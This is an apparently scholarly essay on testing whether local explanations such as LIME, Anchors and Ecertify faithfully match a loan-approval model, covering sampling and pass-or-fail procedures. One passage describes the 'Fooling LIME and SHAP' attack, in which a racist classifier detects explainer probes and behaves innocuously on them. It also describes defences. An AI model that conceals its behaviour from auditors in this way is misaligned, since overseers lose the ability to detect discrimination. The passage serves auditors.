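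In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested a more flexible formula much more widely. Their method, HF-LIME, uses hinges, terms that equal zero up to some value of a feature and rise in a straight line after it. Several hinges added together make a line that bends. For the loan network, the formula could rise steeply from 670 to 680 and level off at 690. HF-LIME draws its copies directly from a ball around the input. It takes this technique from LEMON, an earlier method that fits an ordinary linear formula to the copies.

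Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five datasets, with three kinds of model and six widths, using 50,000 generated test points. The figures below are the typical errors (root mean squared) for a neural network trained on credit data with 15 features:

| Width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

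For this network, most of the improvement over LIME comes from where the copies lie. The hinges add little to LEMON's result at the larger widths. They help more with models built from decision trees, whose outputs change abruptly. At the default width on the same credit data, they reduce the error from 0.145 to 0.090. Across all the tests, Shrestha and colleagues report an average error for HF-LIME 32 per cent below LEMON's. They also write that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout, but their results include exceptions, such as breast-cancer data with a neural network at the default width, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

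Each width has its own test neighbourhood, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable. Within 0.1 of an applicant the network's output hardly changes, so even a constant guess would have a small error.

Hinges also make an explanation longer. HF-LIME sums the weights of all the hinges for a feature and shows the user only the total, which hides the bends that made the surrogate accurate. An assessor who scores the formula with its hinges is then testing something the applicant never sees. The complexity limit should therefore count every hinge, and the applicant should see the formula that passed the test.

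### Neighbours that could not exist

Random changes can produce inputs that no real person could submit. Burger added Gaussian noise to five features of census records, and 73 per cent of the resulting records were impossible. Most of these had a negative capital gain or capital loss. For someone whose gain and loss are both zero, the noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Keeping the natural correlations between features did not help, because the noise still pushed values below zero.

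LIME's own sampling did better on a different set of six features, where only 0.2 per cent of the copies were impossible. However, a detector that flagged 10 per cent of real records as unusual flagged 36 per cent of LIME's copies. Burger also tried resampling from the 150 real records nearest to each input, and the detector flagged only 4 per cent of those samples. Surrogates fitted to them had an average squared error of 0.0064 on other real neighbours, against 0.0172 for surrogates fitted to LIME's copies. The two methods also differ in how far their samples spread, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

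A dishonest vendor can also exploit odd copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that labels defendants as high or low risk purely by race. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from LIME's copies, and combined the two. The combined model uses race for real records and a meaningless feature unrelated to race for anything that looks like a copy.

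In a test using 6,172 records from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts use, the combined model gave the racist answer for every real defendant in the test data, yet LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for all of them. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. On German credit data, with a model that decides by gender, the trick worked for 91 per cent of applicants. The trick depends on detecting LIME's copies reliably, but they were easy enough to recognise. SHAP was harder to fool, though in most cases it also stopped ranking race or gender first.

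This attack would also defeat a fidelity test that used a fresh batch of LIME's copies, because the surrogate really does match the model on such copies. The mismatch would show up only on real defendants. An assessor who tests on actual applications from the bank's files is therefore much harder to deceive, even if the program used artificial neighbours for fitting.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence for assessors who must use artificial neighbours. The defence uses anomaly detection to find models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs, then removes those inputs before fitting the explanation. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME, whose artificial neighbours are less realistic.

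No dataset of photographs contains real neighbours that differ from the original in just one patch. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) blurred patches, added noise or changed the contrast instead of blotting patches out as LIME does. They also measured closeness to the original with a formula designed to match human perception. With this measure, the explanations of a clean image and a slightly damaged version were more alike, on average, than with LIME's usual measure. The explanations were therefore more robust, but this does not show that the surrogates matched the network better.

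### Testing on fresh points, and close to the input

Testing a surrogate on the copies used to fit it makes it look more accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on its flexibility. In the loan example, the narrow formula gets all five decisions right. Suppose a sixth query, at 675, returns 0.83. The formula gives 0.71 there, so it wrongly predicts a refusal. A tree with one leaf per copy would match every copy and could still fail badly elsewhere.

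When a simple surrogate is fitted to plenty of data, its error on the fitting points can be very close to its error on fresh points. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fitted formulas with five weights to 5,000 points each, on 16 datasets. The average error on fresh points never differed from the error on the fitting points by more than 0.005. Testing on fresh points matters more for trees, and when only a few hundred queries are possible.

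Fresh points can still give a misleading average if most of them lie far from the input. Burger's nearly undecided inputs, where the surrogate's error was twice as large close to the input as over the whole neighbourhood, show how this happens. Only 4.3 per cent of the test points fell in the innermost zone, and 78.3 per cent fell in the outermost, where the error was 0.044. The outer zone therefore dominated the average. The formula for Burger's skill score, or Target-Model Skill, with a constant guess as the reference, is:

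skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error / reference's squared error)

This score showed the weakness near the input only because Burger computed it separately for each zone. An average over the whole neighbourhood can miss that weakness, whichever measure is used.

Koriche and colleagues found another way a good average can mislead. Suppose a network approves an applicant, and the explanation cites an income of at least $65,000 and debts below 30 per cent of income. The applicant will assume that others who match on both facts would be approved too. The relevance error is the share of these matching neighbours who get a different answer. For a formula, the matching neighbours are those with the same total. The relevance error is one minus the local sufficiency from the previous section, applied to linear formulas.

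Koriche and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of the 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each network. They turned every feature into yes-or-no facts and made neighbours of each explained input by flipping each fact with a probability of about 27 per cent. In all 160 cases, LIME's formula gave a different output from the network at the explained input. The researchers' own methods require the two to match exactly there, which they call anchoring.

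On the Nomao dataset, LIME had a lower average error over the neighbourhood than the best anchored formula, 0.190 against 0.227. But LIME had a higher relevance error, which is the share of neighbours matching the explanation for which the network gave a different answer. It was 40.5 per cent for LIME and 22.5 per cent for the anchored formula. On credit-approval data the average errors were almost equal, but the relevance error was 4.3 per cent for LIME and 0.7 per cent for the anchored formula. Results varied a lot among the ten inputs in each dataset, so the individual figures are rough, but LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last.

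Anchoring works because it limits the relevance error to a fixed multiple of the average error. With five facts in the explanation, at least 21 per cent of these neighbours match the applicant on all five. An anchored formula gives each of them the applicant's own output, so any whose actual output differs adds to the average error. Even if all the error were in that 21 per cent, the relevance error could be at most 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, times the average error. Without anchoring there is no such limit, however much data is used. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, anchored formulas fitted to 100 points had a lower relevance error than LIME's fitted to 100,000.

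Flipping facts independently creates some implausible neighbours, and nobody has shown that the same gap appears among real neighbours. But anchoring takes little computing time. The faster of the two anchored methods took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor, or under two and a half minutes for 1,000 inputs.

### A pass-or-fail test for one input

For the loan network, with an error threshold of 5 per cent, a test for one applicant could run as follows:

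1. Collect 1,000 neighbours from the applicant's region, real ones if the files hold enough, and split them at random into two halves.
2. Fit a tree of at most three levels to the network's decisions on the first half.
3. Check that the tree gives the network's own decision for the applicant. If it doesn't, the applicant fails.
4. Count the disagreements between tree and network on the second half. This estimates the local loss.
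5. Repeat the count for the neighbours who end up in the same leaf of the tree as the applicant. They match the reasons the applicant will read, so this is the tree's version of the relevance error.

The assessor has to choose a cut-off for step 4. If the assessor allows at most 16 disagreements out of 500, a tree with a true loss of 5 per cent or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The more obvious cut-off, fewer than 25 disagreements, would pass a tree with a true loss of 6 per cent about 15 per cent of the time. However, the stricter cut-off also fails about a third of the trees whose true loss is only 3 per cent.

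Suppose the tree for the applicant with a score of 680 agrees with the network about the applicant and disagrees on 14 of the 500 neighbours, or 2.8 per cent. It passes step 4 under either cut-off. But 90 of the 500 neighbours share the applicant's leaf, and the tree disagrees with the network on 9 of them, or 10 per cent. The tree is accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but noticeably less accurate for the people its explanation describes. Researchers should decide whether that counts as a failure, and record the decision along with the cut-off, before the test begins.

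The record should also limit retries. If the program may fit a new tree after each failure, and every tree has a true loss of 6 per cent, the chance that at least one of five passes the looser cut-off is 56 per cent, even if each is tested on new neighbours. The program can compare any number of trees on the first half of the neighbours, but it should test only one on the second half.

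## Finding how far an explanation holds and how few are needed

In the test for one applicant, the assessor chooses the region first. An assessor can instead fix the required accuracy and look for the largest region in which an explanation reaches it. The size of that region indicates whether a bank needs a new explanation for every applicant or could use the same few for all of them.

### Growing a rule until the prediction stops changing

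Anchors, the method behind the Lending Club rules, searches for the region and the explanation together. An anchor is a list of conditions that the explained input meets, such as "credit score of at least 670 and income of at least $60,000". The conditions define the region, and the surrogate repeats the network's answer for the explained input everywhere inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule A for an input x by two numbers:

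precision = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z meets the conditions in A ]

coverage = Pr[ z meets the conditions in A ]

The program looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with at least 95 per cent precision. For tables, z comes from a file of real records, so this coverage is the rule's local mass. To measure precision, the program fixes the features in the rule and takes the others from a random record. Precision is therefore close to one minus the local loss, but not identical, because combining one person's credit score with another's debts may produce a record that matches no real person.

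Allowing a few exceptions makes rules much shorter. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives an invented example of an approved applicant for whom a rule without exceptions needs six facts. Two facts might be enough if the rule is allowed to be wrong for 2 per cent of the applicants who match it.

Testing every rule would take too long, because even 20 possible conditions allow about a million combinations. Anchors starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each length it keeps the ten most precise candidates, so one unlucky choice doesn't ruin the search.

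Anchors uses an adaptive sampling algorithm, KL-LUCB, to make fewer queries about candidates that are clearly poor. In each round, the algorithm queries the network once for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and once for the other candidate with the highest upper confidence limit on its precision. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a set tolerance above the first candidate's lower limit. Ribeiro and colleagues used a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

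The invented figures below show the choice of a single best condition for the approved applicant with a score of 680. The ranges are ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals, whereas KL-LUCB calculates its own, somewhat wider ones.

| Condition | Same answer, 50 queries | Range | Same answer, 100 queries | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score at least 670 | 88% | 76–95% | 88% | 80–94% |
| Income at least $60,000 | 80% | 66–90% | 80% | 71–87% |
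| Loan at most $20,000 | 40% | 26–55% | no more queries | |

After 50 queries each, the income condition's upper limit is 14 points above the credit-score condition's lower limit, so the search keeps sampling both. After 100 queries each, the difference is 7 points, which is small enough for the search to choose the credit-score condition. That condition's precision is still below 95 per cent, so the search adds a second condition.

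A rule passes only when the lower end of its range is above 95 per cent. Even a perfect rule needs 59 matching answers in a row to pass, because a rule with a precision of exactly 95 per cent would produce such a run with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent.

According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, the default implementation picks the shortest rule rather than the one that covers the largest region, because coverage can take a lot of computation to measure. Short rules tend to apply to more inputs, but an assessor who wants to report region sizes should measure them directly.

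Anchors often apply to few inputs. For small neural networks, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the average anchor applied to 16.6 per cent of loans, 7.6 per cent of census records and 1.1 per cent of records of released prisoners. One man's predicted chance of a high income was 57 per cent, and almost any change to his record changed the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age band, race, education and occupation.

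Anchors can always produce a rule by fixing every feature, so an assessor who uses the method must limit the rule's complexity or require a minimum local mass. With a limit of five conditions, this man's prediction would probably count as unexplained.

### The largest box around an input

Ecertify, the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, takes an explanation that already exists, such as a LIME formula, and measures how far it reaches. The region is a box in which every feature may differ from the explained input by at most w, the half-width. At each point z, the fidelity of the surrogate g to the network f is

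fidelity at z = 1 − | f(z) − g(z) |

The goal is the largest w for which fidelity is at least θ at every point in the box. Most of the experiments use θ = 0.75, which allows a gap of 0.25 between the two outputs. The search has four steps:

1. Query the network at up to Q points in a starting box.
2. If no point violates the threshold, double the half-width and test only the newly added outer part.
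3. If a point violates it, list how far that point lies from the explained input in each feature. The smallest distance greater than the last passing half-width becomes the upper limit. Test the half-width midway between the two.
4. After a fixed number of tests (ten in the experiments), report the largest box that passed. Once there is an upper limit, each pass moves the next test halfway towards it.

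LIME's narrow formula for the applicant with a score of 680 was 0.805 + 0.0188 × (credit score − 680). The network's output stays at 0.95 for scores of 690 and above, while the formula keeps rising. Suppose the formula is close enough at lower scores.

Boxes of 10 and 20 points on either side pass. The box of 40 points fails because the formula's value at 712 is 1.41, far above 0.95. That query is 32 points from the centre, so 32 becomes the upper limit. Boxes of 26 and 22.5 points then fail because of queries at 705 and 702. A box of 21 points passes, with a gap just under 0.25 at 701, so the explanation holds from 659 to 701.

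This result depends heavily on measuring disagreement in output scores instead of decisions. Above 701, the formula and the network still agree on approval, so the formula's decisions stay correct well beyond the box. Inside the box, at 675, the formula wrongly predicts a refusal, but the box passes because the two outputs differ by only 0.12. An assessor who cares about decisions should measure disagreement on decisions, which Ecertify also permits.

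Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the query points. The first, uniform sampling, picks all of them at random from the part under test. The second, uniform incremental sampling, works in rounds, with about 100 queries per round if Q is 1,000. The first round picks two random centres and queries 50 points around each, the second picks four centres and queries 25 points around each, and so on.

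Adaptive incremental sampling concentrates on areas where the explanation is least accurate. Starting with eight centres, it queries four points around each and keeps the four centres with the lowest fidelity nearby. It then queries eight points around each of those, keeps the worst two, and queries 16 points around each. This helps if violations cluster, because an area with poor fidelity but no violation can lead the search to a violation nearby.

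### What a clean run of queries proves

Suppose a share F of the box violates the threshold. One uniformly random query misses the violating part with probability 1 − F, so Q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − F) multiplied by itself Q times. Since 1 − F is never greater than e^(−F),

Pr[ all Q queries miss ] = (1 − F)^Q ≤ exp(−QF)

The table gives this upper limit for several cases.

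| Share of the box in violation, F | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

With F at 0.1 per cent, 1,000 queries can miss every violation up to 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 queries up to 0.7 per cent of the time. Conversely, if 1,000 queries find no violations, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that F is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. Violations are therefore probably rare in a box that Ecertify certifies, but they may still exist.

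For the explained proportion this is usually enough, because an error threshold of 5 per cent is far above 0.3 per cent. However, F is a share of the box's volume, and applicants aren't spread evenly through the box. If a fifth of the real applicants in it have nearly the same income and debts, and the violations lie in that small region, F could be 0.1 per cent while the explanation fails for 20 per cent of the applicants. The assessor therefore still has to test the explanation on real applicants from the box. The problem is worse when there are many features, and *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the finding that accurate regions may have to shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

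Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the same inequality to the lowest fidelity in the box. The lowest value found is within a margin ε of the true minimum with probability at least 1 − exp(−QF), where F is now the share of points whose fidelity is within ε of that minimum. This F is unknown, so they estimate it from the fidelities at the queried points. In a test with ten features and 10,000 uniform queries, the estimated probability was practically 100 per cent.

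They also tried a formula from extreme value theory, which uses the gap between the two lowest fidelities found. For the same test, it guaranteed a probability of only 32 per cent. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't contradict each other, but the higher one deserves caution because if every query misses a small region of violations, the estimate of F will miss it too.

### How well the search works

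To check the search against a known answer, Dhurandhar and colleagues built an artificial function. Near the explained input it is the sum of all the features, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. The gap is a quarter of the sum, and it first reaches 0.25 in the corners of the box where all features are at the same extreme. With d features, the correct half-width is 1/d. These are averages over ten runs with up to 10,000 queries per box:

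| Features | Correct half-width | Uniform | Uniform incremental | Adaptive incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (1.7 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.001 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 (5 s) | 0.000091 (113 s) | 0.000094 (88 s) |

An existing optimisation toolbox, adapted to the same task, found similar widths but took 15 seconds with 10 features and 73 minutes with 10,000.

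The widths are more accurate than the queries alone could make them. In a box with 100 features and a half-width of 0.02, twice the correct size, positive and negative features mostly cancel at a random point, so the gap is typically around 0.03. A gap of 0.25 is so improbable that 10,000 uniform queries would practically never include one, and the box would pass.

The accuracy probably comes from step 3 of the search. If the first box has a half-width of 1, the smallest of a violating point's 100 distances is about 0.01 on average, which happens to be the correct answer. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the largest or the average distance instead, the search overestimated the width in tests with many features. So the table is good evidence that Ecertify is fast, but weak evidence that it would find the violations in a real network.

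They also ran Ecertify on two image datasets and two tabular ones, with five representative inputs from each. Nobody knows the correct widths for these, but the three sampling strategies mostly converged on similar ones. LIME's explanations usually held over much wider regions than SHAP's. For one applicant in HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the applicant's own record, but it stayed above 0.75 over a wide area. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the explained input, but its fidelity drops sooner away from it. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the record itself, so only SHAP's explanation had a region where it held.

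Measuring the reach of one explanation can take up to 10,000 queries, in ten tests of 1,000 each. Doing this for 1,000 applicants could therefore take ten million queries, ten times as many as the basic five-step procedure. The extra queries are easier to justify if the bank can then use each explanation for other applicants.

### Reusing an explanation for similar inputs

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried this on HELOC with a boosted decision tree model. Their program picked a random applicant, computed a LIME explanation and measured its box. It then removed every applicant inside the box and repeated the process with the rest. It needed about a tenth as many explanations as applicants, and under 20 per cent of the queries that explaining each applicant separately with LIME would have taken.

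These savings depend on a loose definition of "inside". An applicant counted if the 60 per cent of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the box, even when the others did not. When the requirement was 80 per cent, almost no other applicants counted, because fewer than 7,000 applicants are spread thinly over 23 features. Ecertify's guarantee doesn't apply to someone who is outside the box on nine features. The evidence for reusing an explanation comes from a direct check, which found that the average fidelity for these applicants was above 0.75.

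The program also dropped applicants whose explanation was below 0.75 at their own record. That is reasonable when counting saved queries, but those applicants have to count as failures when estimating the proportion explained.

In a separate test on 22 applicants, new explanations for people inside a box shared an average of 85 per cent of their top five features with the original explanation, compared with 77 per cent for people outside it. The small difference suggests that many of the same features matter throughout this dataset.

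Reuse can also speed up the search for a new explanation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, report that Anchors can take several hours to explain a single input in some settings, mostly because of the sampling. Their program stores a short, imprecise rule from each earlier search. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier input and adapts the rule stored for it. For example, if both inputs are favourable sentences, it might replace "best" in the rule with "nice" from the new sentence. It then adds conditions until the rule reaches the required precision.

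With Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, this made Anchors 8.74 times faster and reduced samples by 87 per cent. Unlike reuse on HELOC, it still tests the final rule around the new input. An assessor could therefore use it to run more outer samples for the same money without changing what counts as explained.

### Picking a few explanations from hundreds

With hundreds of explanations at hand, a natural question is how few of them would do. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start with a large collection of local explanations and run every one on every input in a dataset, including inputs far from where the explanation came from. They define the coverage of a selected set S as

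coverage of S = share of inputs x for which the smallest loss ℓ( g(x), f(x) ), over all g in S, is at most ε

The loss ℓ measures the difference between an explanation's output and the model's, and ε is the largest loss allowed. An input counts as explained if at least one explanation in the set has a loss of at most ε on it. The share of such inputs differs from the coverage of an anchor, which ignores accuracy.

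Finding the best five explanations out of 500 by brute force would mean checking about 255 billion combinations. ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm instead. It first picks the explanation that covers the most inputs, then the one that adds the most new inputs, and continues until it has k explanations.

The greedy choice can cover slightly fewer applicants than the best choice. Suppose the bank wants two explanations to cover eight applicants. Explanation A fits applicants 2 to 6, B fits 1 to 4, and C fits 5 to 8. The algorithm starts with A because it fits the most applicants, five, and then adds C, for a total of seven. B and C together would have covered all eight.

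There is a limit to how much this can cost. Let M be the number of inputs that the best possible k explanations cover, and c the number that the greedy choices cover so far. The best k would add at least M − c inputs between them, so at least one of them would add (M − c)/k or more. The greedy algorithm picks an explanation that adds at least as many. Each step therefore reduces the shortfall M − c to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size, and after k steps

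coverage ≥ [ 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k ] × best possible coverage ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best possible coverage

The last factor is about 63 per cent. For five explanations, the guarantee rises to 67 per cent. The guarantee is only relative to the best choice from the same collection, so it doesn't ensure a good result if all 500 explanations are poor.

The greedy method did far better in practice than its guarantee. On four datasets, Seppäläinen and colleagues picked five out of 100 LIME explanations, a problem small enough that they could also compute the best possible choice. The greedy sets covered 78 to 86 per cent of inputs on average, and the best possible sets covered 80 to 87 per cent.

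ExplainReduce can also minimise the average loss, or balance loss against coverage. Tests on twelve datasets usually started from 500 explanations. For most datasets, about five explanations matched the model roughly as well as the full collection did, and sometimes better. Only four of the twelve models were neural networks. On simulated particle collisions, a set of four formulas agreed with what physicists expect, for instance that wider sprays of particles come more often from gluons than from quarks.

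### Knowing which explanation applies

The coverage formula uses the smallest loss in the set for each input, so choosing the explanation requires knowing the model's output on that input. Somebody trying to predict the model's answer for a new input doesn't have that output yet. For example, if a set contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", each applicant's decision matches one of the two. The formula therefore gives the set 100 per cent coverage, even though it doesn't explain any of the decisions.

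Less extreme sets of explanations can benefit from the same effect. If five explanations each fit a random 30 per cent of applicants, independently of one another, about 83 per cent of applicants will have at least one that fits (1 − 0.7⁵). But if a user picks one at random, it fits only 30 per cent of the time. The bank could run the network first and choose an explanation that matches the network's decision, but then the match would prove nothing, as with "approve everyone".

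Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to match new inputs to explanations. In their tests, they gave each new input the explanation assigned to the nearest input in the original data. They say this method has obvious limitations but found that it worked reasonably well, and they used it to get their results for about five explanations on new inputs.

In the census data, a single linear formula for everybody covered only about 60 per cent of the original records, and the local explanations did better. On new records, however, the single formula matched the network more closely than even the full collection of local explanations. Choosing the wrong local explanation for new records is a likely cause, though the local formulas may also have fitted the original records too closely.

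Anchors avoid the matching problem because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. To test how much this helps, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers, with the option of saying "I don't know". On the census data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43 per cent of cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89 per cent of cases, but only 68 per cent of those predictions were right.

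The results for released prisoners were less one-sided. After one explanation, both groups were right about 98 per cent of the time, and the LIME group answered more often. After a second explanation, accuracy fell to 73 per cent with LIME but only to 96 per cent with anchors. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few students, but they fit the idea that people apply a formula where it no longer holds.

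Explanations with clear limits cover fewer inputs. For a model of boosted trees on the prisoner data, a single anchor applied to 4.8 per cent of records on average, and ten well-chosen anchors together applied to about half. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues would then warn the user and perhaps require higher precision.

To count the predictions explained by a small set of explanations, an assessor should use one batch of applicants to fix both the set and the rule for matching explanations to applicants. On a fresh batch, the program assigns each applicant an explanation without looking at the network's answer, then measures that explanation's local loss among the applicant's neighbours. If at least one explanation in the set passes the test for 86 per cent of the fresh applicants, but the assigned one passes for only 71 per cent,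 the explained proportion is 71 per cent.

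## Sampling the inputs and computing the proportion explained

The explained proportion is defined for inputs drawn from the data distribution. An assessor without a sample from that distribution can obtain inputs in other ways, but the proportion then applies to the distribution those inputs come from.

| Source of outer samples | What the share describes |
|---|---|
| Held-out records | Inputs like those on file |
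| Uniform random draws | All allowed inputs, counted equally |
| Space-filling points | The same, often with less error if there are few features |
| Generated inputs | Whatever the generator tends to produce |
| Wang-Landau sampling | All possible inputs, sorted by the network's output |

### Records from actual use

For the loan network, the obvious source of inputs is the bank's file of past applications. The assessor should leave out any applications that the vendor used to train the network, because a network may give more extreme scores to examples it was trained on. The assessor should also leave out any applications they used to choose the explainer's settings.

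Measuring a network's accuracy requires correct answers, which people often have to supply by hand. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, therefore look for ways to estimate accuracy from few test cases. Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct answers, so a bank's sample can include people it refused loans, even though it never learns whether they would have repaid.

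Guerriero and colleagues warn that a sample chosen to resemble past use can overstate a network's accuracy once conditions change. Such a sample could overstate the explained proportion in the same way.

### Uniform draws and evenly spread points

If the loan product is new and the bank has no file of past applicants, a program can draw every feature uniformly from its allowed range. The resulting proportion is correct for those inputs but may not describe the bank's real applicants. Suppose that 30 per cent of real applicants have credit scores from 650 to 699, and that the trees explain half of the predictions in that band and 90 per cent elsewhere. The trees then explain 78 per cent of the predictions for real applicants. Uniform draws put only 9 per cent of inputs in that band, which covers 50 of the 551 possible scores, so the proportion explained rises to 86 per cent.

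Drawing each feature separately also produces odd combinations of values. Burger added random noise to records of breast tumours, whose average radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. A detector designed to flag about 10 per cent of real records flagged 66 per cent of the noisy records when the noise was independent for each feature, and 12 per cent when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, it flagged about 7 per cent either way. Uniform draws ignore correlations altogether, so they would probably produce more odd combinations than adding noise to real records does.

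Random points also leave gaps and form clusters. In the one-feature example with narrow windows, the true share is 84 per cent. A hundred evenly spaced inputs give exactly that figure, while a hundred random ones have a margin of error of about 7 points. For several features, programs often use Sobol sequences, lists of points designed to fill a box evenly.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) explains a network's predictions by querying it at Sobol points throughout the allowed range of inputs, then splitting that range into smaller and smaller boxes. It stops splitting a box once a linear formula accounts for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output there, or when the box holds too few points. Every input then falls in exactly one box and can be explained without further queries.

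An assessor should first test each formula on fresh points. The assessor could then add up the volumes of the boxes where the formula fits well enough to get the proportion explained under uniform draws, or count the real applicants in those boxes to get the share of applicants explained.

GLEAMS assumes that all features are continuous. Its results also got worse as the number of features grew. Visani and colleagues scored how well each explanation's ranking of the features matched the features' measured effects, with 1 as a perfect match. For a neural network trained on wine data, GLEAMS scored 0.77 and LIME 0.51. On house-price data, which has more features, GLEAMS scored −0.19 and LIME 0.63. Visani and colleagues expect more Sobol points to help.

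Evenly spread points are not independent, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. The assessor can instead repeat the estimate with several randomly shifted sets of points and see how much the results vary.

### Generated inputs

Uniform draws are useless for photographs because nearly all the resulting images are static. Kleinlein and colleagues note that we usually can't sample from the true distribution of real images. A generative model can produce realistic pictures instead, but the explained proportion then describes the pictures the generative model tends to make, which may include too many of some kinds and none of others.

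Some generated pictures don't show anything the network was built to recognise. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) checks for this with 364 participants. Two people looked at each picture and either named what it showed or marked it as invalid, for example as "not a handwritten digit". The researchers then counted the pictures where both people agreed about validity.

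Checking that inputs are valid matters most for generators that search for a network's mistakes. According to *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), earlier research found that inputs generated to make a network fail were more likely to be invalid when the network was good. This is plausible, since a good network makes few mistakes on valid pictures. Even the valid pictures from such a search are not a random sample, so the share of predictions explained among them is not an estimate of the share in actual use.

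### Sampling the whole input space

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, set out to describe a network's outputs over every possible input, static included. Their method estimates how many inputs lead to each level of output. It adapts an algorithm that physicists use to count the states of a system at each energy level:

1. Divide the range of outputs into bins, and set the estimated log count of inputs in each bin to zero.
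2. Make a small change to the current input. If the new output falls in a bin with a lower estimate, the change is likely to be accepted; if the estimate is higher, the program usually rejects it.
3. Raise the estimate for the bin where the program now is.
4. Once the program has visited all bins about equally often, halve the size of the increases and continue.

The rising estimates drive the program away from common outputs towards rare ones. The original algorithm changes pixels at random. Liu and colleagues use the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output, to choose changes that are likely to lead to rarer outputs. This requires access to the network's weights as well as the ability to query it.

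The first test of the method used black-and-white pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only 33,554,432 such pictures, so a computer could run the network on all of them to find the true distribution. The estimated distribution matched it almost exactly.

They then used a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Negative outputs mean zero and positive outputs mean one. Real digits had outputs between −20 and 12, but most possible pictures had outputs around −55. The original algorithm covered only outputs from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. The gradient version soon covered outputs from −55 to 18. The researchers inspected hundreds of pictures and found no recognisable digits, even where the outputs were typical of real digits.

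The estimated counts for this network are less trustworthy than those for the small pictures. Liu and colleagues report that pictures with an output of 18 are rarer than those with an output near −55 by a factor of e^5500. That factor is impossible, because there are only 256^784 possible pictures, or about e^4347. Liu and colleagues also have no proof that the method converges, and their run on a larger network, ResNet-18, had not fully converged.

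The whole input space would be a poor basis for the explained proportion even if the counts were perfect. If nearly all possible pictures have outputs around −55, the surrogate "always zero" agrees with the network almost everywhere, so the explained proportion would be close to 100 per cent whatever the network did with real digits.

### Searching for failures without distorting the share

An assessor may want to find as many unexplained predictions as possible, to see what they have in common or to warn users about them. Random sampling is inefficient for this if such predictions are rare. Concentrating on inputs where the explanation is likely to fail finds more of them, but the share explained in that sample will underestimate the share explained overall.

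Suppose that 5 per cent of applicants have scores close to the network's decision boundary, and that the trees explain 40 per cent of predictions there and 90 per cent elsewhere. The program takes half of its 1,000 samples from near the boundary. It records 200 passes there and 450 elsewhere, a raw share of 65 per cent. The correct share is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 90% = 87.5%

The program gets this from the samples by weighting each result by p/q, where p is the input's probability in actual use and q is its probability under the sampling scheme. Results from near the boundary get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the others get 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted number of passes is 200 × 0.1 + 450 × 1.9 = 875 out of 1,000.

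This is importance sampling, and its general formula, as in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), is

estimated share = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the sampled inputs x that pass

The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true share. This requires known selection probabilities and a nonzero chance of selecting every input that occurs in use. A search that only follows the worst results from one input to the next meets neither condition.

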